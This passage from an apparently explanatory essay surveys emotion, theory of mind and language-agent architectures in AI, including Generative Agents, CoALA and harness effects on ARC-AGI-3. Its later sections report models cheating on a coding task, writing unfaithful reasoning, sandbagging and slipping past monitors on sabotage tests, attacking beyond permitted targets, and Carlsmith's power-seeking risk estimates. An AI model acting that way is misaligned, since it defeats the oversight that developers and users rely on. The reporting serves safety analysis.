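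This is much stronger evidence than a model's remarks about its feelings, because the researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed as a result. But it still comes from a developer's study of one of its own models. Sofroniew and colleagues mention related results from other groups. Wang and colleagues traced emotional expression to particular components inside language models and changed that expression by altering those components. Soligo and colleagues studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce them.

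Unlike the emotions in EMA and Psi, the vectors respond to the emotions of any character, whether the user, someone in a story or the assistant the model is playing. They mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the study found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The model can instead look back at earlier text, which may make its responses consistent without anything like a mood.

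### Whether human-level AI needs emotion

Any agent with several goals and limited time needs some way to set priorities, interrupt itself and stop thinking. If "emotion" means only that, the claim that human-level AI needs it is very plausible. But ordinary programs that nobody would call emotional can have these abilities too. Simon's own example of a simple interrupt was EPAM, a program that models verbal learning and could break off to attend to a new syllable.

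There is little evidence for the stronger claim that a machine needs something like the human set of emotions. EMA was designed to resemble people, so its resemblance can't settle what a different design would need. The maze experiment found a speed advantage on one small task. The language model results show that emotion vectors influence behaviour, including harmful behaviour, but not that a model would lose its general abilities without them. A better test would remove the emotional mechanism from a capable system, leave its other ways of setting priorities intact, and measure which tasks the system could no longer do.

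A system that needs no emotions of its own may still need to understand people's emotions. For that, it would need knowledge about emotion, which a program could have in the same way it has knowledge about digestion.

### Whether such a program feels anything

Everything described so far concerns what emotion does. Simon set aside people's reports of their feelings, and Marsella and Gratch say that EMA's emotion labels are mainly a convenience. If a programmer renamed "fear" as "state 4" throughout the program, the agent would still back away from the pigeon, so the label is no evidence that the agent feels afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that their results do not imply any subjective experience.

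Researchers looking for evidence that a program has feelings would first need a theory of which processes produce feelings. They would need to test that theory on people, who can report what they feel, for example by comparing brain activity that comes with a reported feeling to similar activity that doesn't. They could then look for those processes inside the program. A language model's own reports would be weak evidence, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them.

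The answer could depend heavily on the theory of emotion. Some theories hold that emotions are fundamentally states of the body, in which case both EMA and language models lack what emotion requires. Others hold that the right organisation of processes is enough, whatever the material. On those theories, EMA might still be much too simple, and the answer for a language model would depend on details such as whether a feeling has to last from one moment to the next.

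## PsychSim and Generative Agents: modelling other minds

EMA's agent gets angry at whoever caused a bad event, but people usually also consider what that person knew. If a man walks off with someone else's coat, its owner will be less angry once she realises he thought it was his. To realise this, she has to represent a belief that she knows is false. Psychologists call the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind".

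Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test, the false-belief test, in 1983. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "the box" has used their own knowledge instead of Sally's. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), children can interpret such beliefs accurately from about age four. In a control version, Sally watches Anne move the marble, so "the box" is correct. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this control because a program that fails it has probably not understood the story.

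Researchers disagree about how people do this. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes several positions. One is that children learn how minds behave much as scientists develop theories, using the same learning ability they use for everything else. Alan Leslie argued instead for an innate mechanism that deals only with mental states. A third is that people imagine themselves in the other person's situation and see what they themselves would decide. Theory of mind would be part of the architecture if Leslie is right, but mostly learned content if children develop it like any other theory.

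Theory of mind is useful in most dealings with other people. A teacher has to judge which words her pupils already know. A seller wants to know the most a buyer would pay, which the buyer has good reason to hide. A liar tries to create a false belief and then has to remember who holds it. Cooperation can also require theory of mind. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth four hares, each hunter should go for the stag only if she thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do the same. That likelihood depends partly on what the other hunter expects her to do.

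Some social behaviour needs much less. Gurney and colleagues give the example of buying sweets, where both people follow a familiar script. Another example is "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other person's last move.

### Models inside models

Marsella, one of EMA's creators, developed the program PsychSim with David Pynadath to simulate social situations. In *PsychSim*, Marsella, Pynadath and Read illustrate it with a school bully, his victim, a group of onlookers and a teacher. Each agent has goals with numerical weights. The bully wants power for himself, less power for the victim and the teacher, and laughter from the onlookers. A sadistic bully puts the most weight on harming the victim, and an attention-seeking bully puts the most on the laughter.

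Each agent's beliefs include a model of every other agent's goals, beliefs and behaviour. To choose an action, the bully simulates each option, uses his models to predict how the others will respond, and adds up how well the results satisfy his goals. His model of the teacher can contain her model of him, so he can act on a belief such as "the teacher thinks I think she is weak". This nesting has to stop at a fixed depth.

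The same models help an agent decide whether to believe what it hears. If the teacher warns that the principal will punish bullying, the bully's program replays past events to check whether they make more sense if the warning is true. It also takes into account what he would gain by believing it, what the teacher would gain if he did, and how much he trusts and supports her.

These factors plausibly contribute to persuasion, but a successful simulation is weak evidence that people combine them this way. PsychSim lets a user specify how the characters should behave initially, then adjusts their parameters to produce that behaviour. Only the characters' later behaviour, such as the bully's reaction to a new punishment, could count as a prediction.

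### How deep the nesting should go

Suppose Ann wants to hide the last biscuit from Ben, who has time to look in only one place. She can put it in a tin or a jar. If Ben doesn't find it, the biscuit is worth 1 to her if she used the tin and 0.8 if she used the jar, because it goes slightly stale there. A depth-zero reasoner has no model of the other person's reasoning. A depth-one reasoner models the other person as a depth-zero reasoner, and a depth-two reasoner models them as a depth-one reasoner.

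| Person and depth | What they expect | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, depth 0 | Ben is equally likely to look in either place | Uses the tin (0.5 against 0.4) |
| Ben, depth 1 | Ann will use the tin | Looks in the tin |
| Ann, depth 2 | Ben will look in the tin | Uses the jar (0.8 against 0) |

At depth three Ben would look in the jar, and at depth four Ann would go back to the tin. Thinking further ahead than the other person does can also be a mistake. If Ben does choose at random, Ann's depth-two plan earns her 0.4, while the simple one would have earned 0.5. Gurney and colleagues report that people seldom go much beyond two steps. PsychSim's agents all plan, but they assume that other agents do little planning. This reduces the computation the simulation needs and, its designers argue, makes it more humanlike.

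The computation required grows quickly because every model contains further models. In a group of four, if each agent models three possible versions of each of the other three, it needs 9 models at depth one. Each of those contains 9 more, which makes 81 at depth two and 729 at depth three.

Even one layer can take a lot of computation. In *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007), the bully considers how much the teacher might care about each of the three students. If these weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers, and in steps of 0.01 there are 5,151. The teacher can respond in seven ways to each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker do, so she has 7⁴, or 2,401, possible policies.

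Pynadath and Marsella solved this by ignoring differences that do not affect what the teacher does. A bully then needed to distinguish only four or five of the 66 teachers, depending on his own goals. Only eight of the 2,401 policies occurred across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher. This suggests that a mind can manage with much simpler models of other people than the number of possibilities implies. But the program had to work out each teacher's behaviour before it could discard the duplicates, and the test assumed that everyone already knew the onlooker's goals exactly.

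### Twenty-five characters in a small town

PsychSim's agents can reason only about the goals and actions that somebody has entered. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model, which already contained broad knowledge of how people behave. The researchers populated a simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters and gave each one a paragraph about its job and relationships. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT then generated the characters' actions and speech.

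A language model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than the record of a character's life. Park and colleagues therefore gave each character a "memory stream", a list of everything it had seen, done or heard in ordinary sentences. Before the character acts, the program scores each memory and gives the language model the highest-scoring ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

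Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it stores the memory. Relevance is the similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of the memory and the current situation. The program then rescales all three scores so that the lowest value of each among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

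Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, is considering who could help with her Valentine's Day party, and she has only three memories. The table shows each raw value, with the rescaled value in brackets.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fridge is empty (1 hour ago) | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.1 (0) | 1.00 |
| Maria likes decorating (24 hours ago) | 0.887 (0.48) | 6 (0.67) | 0.9 (1) | 2.15 |
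| Sam is running for mayor (48 hours ago) | 0.786 (0) | 8 (1) | 0.3 (0.25) | 1.25 |

The memory about Maria gets the highest score by a wide margin. ACT-R's activation equation also combines recency with context, but it counts every past encounter with a fact, whereas this score counts only the latest retrieval. Park and colleagues chose their formula because it worked, without fitting it to data on human memory.

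The program makes a character reflect when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The language model reads the latest 100 memories, suggests three questions they could answer, retrieves memories relevant to each and writes conclusions. These go into the memory stream too, so later reflections can build on them. The researchers asked a student named Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. He chose a neighbour he often passed in the dormitory when he had no reflections to draw on, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

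Planning keeps an agent's behaviour sensible over a whole day. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is reasonable at each of those times. The program therefore outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It revises the plan when something happens that the agent should react to.

Smallville has no separate component for theory of mind. When one character meets another, the program retrieves what the first remembers about the second, and the language model uses those memories to generate what happens next. But each character has a separate memory stream, and therefore a limited view of the world. If someone empties the fridge after Isabella leaves, her records stay out of date until she returns, so she can hold a false belief much as Sally does. Park and colleagues did not test the further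 step of recognising that someone else holds a false belief.

### The party and the mistakes

At the start of a two-day simulation, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers found the conversation in which each of the others had heard the news, so none had made it up. The number of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222 out of a possible 300.

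Isabella invited guests and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five of the 12 invited characters attended. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four expressed interest but made no plan to go. The researchers had supplied only Isabella's idea for the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. Still, the result comes from a single run of one simulated town, and parties like this are common in the text that language models learn from.

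The researchers also tested which parts of the program mattered. They interviewed the characters with various memories switched off and had people write answers in character for comparison. A hundred judges ranked the answers by believability, and a rating system similar to chess ratings converted the rankings to scores.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
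| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| People writing in character | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

Each part of the program clearly helped. The full program also outscored the human writers, but they were online workers, not novelists or actors, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference from those of the program without memories. The judges were rating believability, which is a standard for fictional characters, and a character can be believable without behaving as any real person would.

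The errors were often odd. Tom knew he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Yuriko confused her neighbour Adam Smith with the economist of the same name and said he had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Some characters walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied bathroom. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion, even for a networking event at her party, and gradually took on other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspected that this agreeableness came from training the language model to follow instructions. If so, the simulation would be poorly suited to studying bargaining or conflict.

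Longer simulations may make these problems worse. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which used a similar design, warns that memory gets less reliable over long periods and that characters may come to behave alike. Researchers have nevertheless run much larger simulations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work on societies of up to a million agents.

### Copies of a thousand real people

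In 2024, Park and another group of colleagues tried to simulate real people. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the simulations matched them about 69% of the time. The study's headline accuracy of 85% is 69 divided by 81, so it measures how well the simulations did relative to the participants' own consistency. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% on the same measure, so the interviews added information. The interview-based simulations were worse at predicting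 how people would behave in games with money.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a related check in 2025, with simulations built from long questionnaires instead of interviews. Across 19 new studies, the simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were simpler ones based only on demographic facts. The correlation between a simulation's answers and those of the person it modelled was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, because if nine people in ten say yes to a question, a program that always says yes is 90% accurate but can't identify who said no. Such simulations may therefore be more useful for estimating what a population thinks than for predicting an individual's answers.

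### Testing language models on false beliefs

Language models began passing false-belief tests around 2023, which started an argument over whether they had learned to represent beliefs or only to recognise a famous puzzle. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main early results. Michal Kosinski used 40 new tests so that GPT-4 could not have memorised them. An assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

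Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tests. In one original test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original but still attributed the false belief to her in the changed version. A system that had learned the usual answer to this kind of story would be expected to make this mistake. But the model may also have overlooked the word "transparent", which would be a failure of comprehension more than of theory of mind.

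*Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a language model usually reads the full story, including the parts a character missed, so it is hard to tell whether its answer is based on what the character saw or on the full story. The study had GPT-4 choose an action in response to a speaker with a false belief. For example, if Sally asks for the basket because she thinks her marble is in it, a helpful person who saw Anne move the marble to the box might hand her the box instead. GPT-4 often chose without taking the speaker's belief into account.

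Other evidence is more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that leading models match people on many of these tests, though simple changes can still make them fail. It also describes studies of small models whose internal activity distinguishes what a character believes from what is true, which suggests that they don't rely only on familiar wording. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* argues that models cope better with altered tests when they reason before answering. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) finds that most authors remain sceptical, but much of their evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Those models' failures show that passing the standard test proves little, but they are much weaker evidence of what the best models can do now.

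### Predicting people and caring about them

PsychSim keeps an agent's model of others separate from its goals. Suppose the bully correctly predicts that teasing will reduce the victim's power by 0.2. If his weight on the victim's power is −0.5, he counts this as a gain of 0.1. If a programmer changes only that weight, to +0.5, he counts the same outcome as a loss of 0.1 and has a reason to stop. A cruel person can likewise understand someone as well as a kind person can. Social instincts often connect understanding with concern in people, but a machine that can predict others will not necessarily care about them.

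Social skill can also give a system great influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Champion debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a language model increased it by 21.3 pence.

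This was not a test of theory of mind, and much of the advantage seems to have come from how much information the models supplied. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to the individual helps much. A system may therefore be able to persuade people without understanding them well.

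Five to ten months later, the models' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were inaccurate. Charities and fraudsters could both use this ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with harmful aims could use it on the people responsible for checking the system's safety.

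## Language agents: architectures built around language models

Each character in Smallville was a language model joined to a memory stream and a daily plan. Developers now build systems of this kind, called language agents, to write software, do research and answer customers' questions. A language agent is a language model with memory, tools and a control loop that let it pursue goals. The software around the model, which manages its memory and actions, is called the harness.

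A language model needs a harness because it keeps no information between calls. A program must resend any earlier text that the model needs. By 2023 developers had found many ways around this limitation, and each group described its own in different terms. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University argued in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that the vocabulary used for decades to describe Soar and related architectures would also suit these systems. They called their framework CoALA.

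### Memories, actions and a cycle

CoALA divides an agent's memory into the same four stores as Soar. Working memory holds the agent's goal, its latest observations and any conclusions it has reached. Each time the program calls the language model, it turns part of this memory into text for the model. Episodic and semantic memory work much as they do in Soar, except that their contents are mostly ordinary text.

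A language agent's procedural memory consists of the skill in the model's weights (the connection strengths set during training) and the agent's ordinary program code. An agent can start with no episodes or facts in its long-term memory, but its designers have to supply the procedural memory because the agent can't run without it.

External actions observe or affect the world outside the agent, for example by moving a robot, sending a message or editing a file. Internal actions are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the language model to draw new conclusions from what is in working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

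In each cycle, a language agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Soar's operators go through much the same stages, but Soar needs rules for each stage in advance. A language model can suggest and evaluate actions in situations that no programmer foresaw.

Sumers and colleagues support the borrowing with an analogy between language models and probabilistic production systems. A production rule can rewrite one string of symbols as another, and a language model similarly turns a text X into X followed by a continuation Y, where each possible Y has its own probability P(Y | X). A chain of calls is then a sequence of productions. For example, the first might add an answer to a question, the second a critique of the answer, and the third a better answer. Researchers don't have to write these productions by hand, which was the work that held Soar back,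 but they can't read them because the productions are spread over billions of weights.

### One repair, cycle by cycle

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program charges customers who spend exactly £50. A programmer asks an agent to correct this and tells it not to change any tests without asking her. (A test is a small program that checks whether the main one gives the right result.)

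| Cycle | New in working memory | Proposed actions | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An earlier change to the delivery rule made the invoices wrong | Edit the checkout file; search for every copy of the rule | Search |
| 2 | The checkout and invoice files both say "more than 50" | Edit one file; edit both | Edit both to say "50 or more" |
| 3 | Both edits are in place | Finish; run the tests | Run all 40 tests |
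| 4 | One test fails because it expects a charge at exactly £50 | Change the test; undo the edits; ask the programmer | Ask |
| 5 | The programmer replies that this test is out of date and should change | Change the test and run all 40 again | Change and run |
| 6 | All 40 tests pass | Finish; store what it has learned | Store "the delivery rule is in two files" |

In the first cycle, the agent retrieves the earlier mistake from episodic memory. When the model evaluates the two proposals, it might rate the immediate edit 4 out of 10, because the invoices could go wrong again, and the search 8, so the program selects the search. The last cycle is a learning action that adds a fact to semantic memory, so the agent can skip a search next time. The agent could also add to its procedural memory by saving a short program that finds every copy of a rule.

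Whether an action is internal or external depends on who controls what it acts on. Here the agent edits the company's shared files, so the edit is external. If it first tried the change on a private copy that nobody else could alter, CoALA would count that as reasoning.

Few agents in 2023 did all of this. ReAct, one of the simplest, reasons once and then acts, without comparing options, and has no long-term memory for facts or events. Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft, writes a program for each new skill, such as fighting a zombie. If the program works, Voyager keeps it in a library for later skills to use. Voyager did worse when its builders removed the library. Tree of Thoughts compares several options, but it works on self-contained problems such as crosswords, and its only external action is to submit an answer.

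CoALA is a way of describing agents, and Sumers and colleagues did not test whether agents designed with it perform better. It would describe a system equally well if the builders had never thought about human memory, so matching its description is no evidence that an agent thinks as people do.

### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a solution that takes more actions than people need earns less than full marks.

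In September 2026 ARC Prize, which created the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. It published the results below in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
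| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same in both columns. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes, but it must select what goes in them. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot see. It also uses compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary.

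Suppose on move 12 the model infers that a red switch turns a bridge and generates three possible explanations for a locked door. With the standard harness, these ideas carry over to move 13 only if the model wrote them in its notes, whereas the Provider Adapter lets it continue from where it stopped.

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores with each harness and come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at high effort, the gap is 45 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

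A comparison from July 2026 gave a similar result with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its earlier moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. They estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

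OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it did not report how much each of the two changes contributed. But ARC Prize later found the same kind of gap in its own runs with Astra, and the effect does not seem to be limited to OpenAI's models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from the chip company Nvidia.

What an agent keeps in memory can therefore matter more than how long it thinks, but this doesn't show that the memory has to resemble a person's. Any program that loses its intermediate results will do badly, including a chess program that isn't human-like. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness has separate stores for events, facts and skills, and neither makes the model compare several actions before choosing one. The standard harness, with its notebook, is arguably closer to how a person would tackle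 a long puzzle.

Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness removed information that Astra had learned to use. A proper test would compare a human-like design with a different kind of design that preserved the same information, using a model whose training favoured neither.

### Cognitive models as templates

Engineers who design a harness must choose how its modules pass text to one another and what instructions each module gets. Six modules that run in a fixed order can be connected in 26,704 patterns that leave no module unconnected. Trying every pattern is impractical, especially in fields such as healthcare where there is little data to test them on. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should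 instead start from designs that psychologists and AI researchers have already worked out.

A template is a graph G = (V, E). V is a set of modules, each of which is a language model or a tool that takes in text and produces text. E is a set of arrows that show which modules receive each module's output. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a module runs when all its inputs are ready.

One example is the Modular Agentic Planner, which Webb and colleagues based on theories of the prefrontal cortex. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, illustrates how its six modules could work together. The decomposer sets a subgoal, such as freeing the largest disc. The actor proposes moves, the monitor rejects any that put a larger disc on a smaller one, and the predictor works out the resulting position. The evaluator estimates how close that position is to the subgoal,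 and the orchestrator determines when to move on to the next subgoal. The planner did well on this puzzle and on a standard set of planning problems.

Another agent helps people word a message by drafting several options and simulating how different readers would react to each. One theory of conversation holds that speakers do the same. Human judges preferred the agent's suggestions to those of simpler versions of the agent.

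Liu and colleagues also argue that knowledge about which design is better can carry over to language agents. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of 20 offices and does not know which. Under a method called posterior sampling, it keeps trying offices that could be right until it finds the correct one, which takes 10.5 trips on average. Information-directed sampling also allows trips that cannot deliver the parcel but provide information, so the robot visits the directory first and delivers the parcel on its second trip. Arumugam and Griffiths built language agents on both methods and compared them in a preliminary test on a single number-guessing game. The agent using information-directed sampling came closer to the best possible strategy, as the theory predicts.

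These examples make templates seem a sensible starting point, but they are weaker evidence for human-like design. Liu and colleagues collected successes rather than a representative sample of attempts. The sampling methods come from AI, not psychology. Even in the brain-inspired planner, a programmer might add the check for illegal moves without having read any neuroscience. To credit the planner's performance to the theory of the prefrontal cortex, researchers would have to show that the theory's division of labour works better than others that use the language model just as much.

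### Whether training absorbs the design

The opposing view is that a hand-designed template helps only until better training makes it unnecessary. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that could list its possible actions, simulate each one and keep its whole history within a single very long text. A later model might do the same inside its network without producing any text. They thought both cases unlikely in the near future.

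Part of this has since happened. To solve the problem "Alisa has 5 apples and Ben has 2 more than she does; how many do they have together?", an early design used one call to a language model to split it into two questions, how many Ben has and how many they have together, and further calls to answer them. Liu and colleagues concede that reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, often break problems down without such help. They now consider it an open question how explicit templates could help these models with longer tasks.

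Astra also built some of its own tools. In a third harness that let it run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what it saw, according to ARC Prize. This resembles Voyager's library of skills, except that Astra created its tools as it needed them, without a library planned by its designers.

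The ARC-AGI-3 results do not fully support either view. Astra's score at maximum effort fell by 36 points when ARC Prize changed how its memory worked, so training had not given the model everything useful. Yet the harness that helped was the one its training had prepared it for, not one modelled on a theory of the mind. Planning seems easier to train into a model than memory, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so something outside them has to record what happened last week.

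Restrictions are even harder to build into the model itself. A model can learn not to delete files, but a harness that gives it no way to delete them prevents deletion even if that training fails. This kind of control is part of the argument that language agents are a safer form of AI.

### Goals and plans in plain English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued, when GPT-4 was a leading model, that language agents reduce or avoid three well-known problems compared with systems that learn a goal through reinforcement learning.

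It is hard to write a reward function that captures what people want. Researchers once tried to teach a simulated robot to put a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick over. A language agent can instead receive the instruction in English, and its language model can distinguish stacking a brick from turning it over.

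Even with a good reward, a system can learn the wrong goal. One agent was trained to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. It kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed. A language agent can use common sense to work out that spare keys are useless.

The third problem is that people cannot easily tell why a neural network acts as it does. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans, however, are sentences in a file. If the agent repairing the shop planned to change the failing test without asking, the programmer could read the plan and stop it, or the harness could have another model check every plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model that writes the plans remains hard to interpret, but we can understand a person's reasons even though their neurons are also hard to interpret.

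To illustrate how much this might matter, they start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people lose control of AI. Each probability in the table assumes that human-level AI exists and that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
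| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The large reductions lower the risk 200-fold and the small ones about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest roughly tenfold. The sizes of the reductions are their own judgements, so the table shows how far the risk would fall if they were right about language agents, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

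Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, reached a similar view in 2023. He emphasised that an agent that thinks in English can weigh ethical goals against its other goals, much as people do. The harness can make the agent check each plan against its ethical goals and call for a human if the plan might violate them, change them or remove the agent from human control. Herd also warned that developers might move to agents whose main processing is not in language, or that a model's words might stop matching the processing behind them.

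Developers can instruct a language agent in English, but they still use rewards to train the model inside it. In Anthropic's study of emotion vectors, Claude had a plain description of its programming task but sometimes cheated even without any added emotion. Claude presumably understood the request, so the difficulty is getting a model to follow instructions it understands.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the action

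Reading an agent's plan helps only if the plan determines what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added hints such as "I think the answer is (B)" to their questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the models in language agents would not get biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make this mistake when they tried similar prompts. The first part of this reply is weak, because an agent that reads web pages and emails will encounter plenty of opinions.

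OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

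OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags relied on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would also get fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning.

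The decline was not a complete surprise. Several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper in 2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Astra also reportedly uses a looped design, in which the network processes its internal activity repeatedly before producing a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

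The best reply to the objection is that a plan in a language agent's memory is an input to the next step, whereas a chain of thought is text the model writes on its way to an answer and may leave out what influenced that answer. The programmer can change "edit both files" to "edit only the invoice file" in the plan and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too. She can also read the commands the agent sends, whatever reasoning produced them.

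That reply is strongest when the agent's memory is readable, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that relying on readable memory can lower scores. The standard harness relied on notes that anyone could inspect, though Astra wrote many of them in a shorthand such as "extend8 to3". The harness that preserved reasoning outsiders could not see scored much higher. OpenAI can monitor that reasoning for its own models, but customers and independent testers have to trust the company to do so.

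### Tendencies inside the model

A more capable model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future "GPT-10" that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves some other purpose. They argue that the model would have no reason to mislead anyone, because it would not know that its answers controlled an agent. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing the plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

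The first part of this reply no longer holds, because OpenAI trains its models to use tools over long tasks, in settings much like those in which customers use them. A model therefore has ample opportunity to learn that its words lead to actions. The second part is better, although it assumes that people can read the memory and recognise a harmful plan.

Tests can measure some of these tendencies directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission. If the two models had the same instructions and harness, the difference came from the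 models themselves, so training can reduce a bad tendency as well as create one. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and a score of zero on one test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

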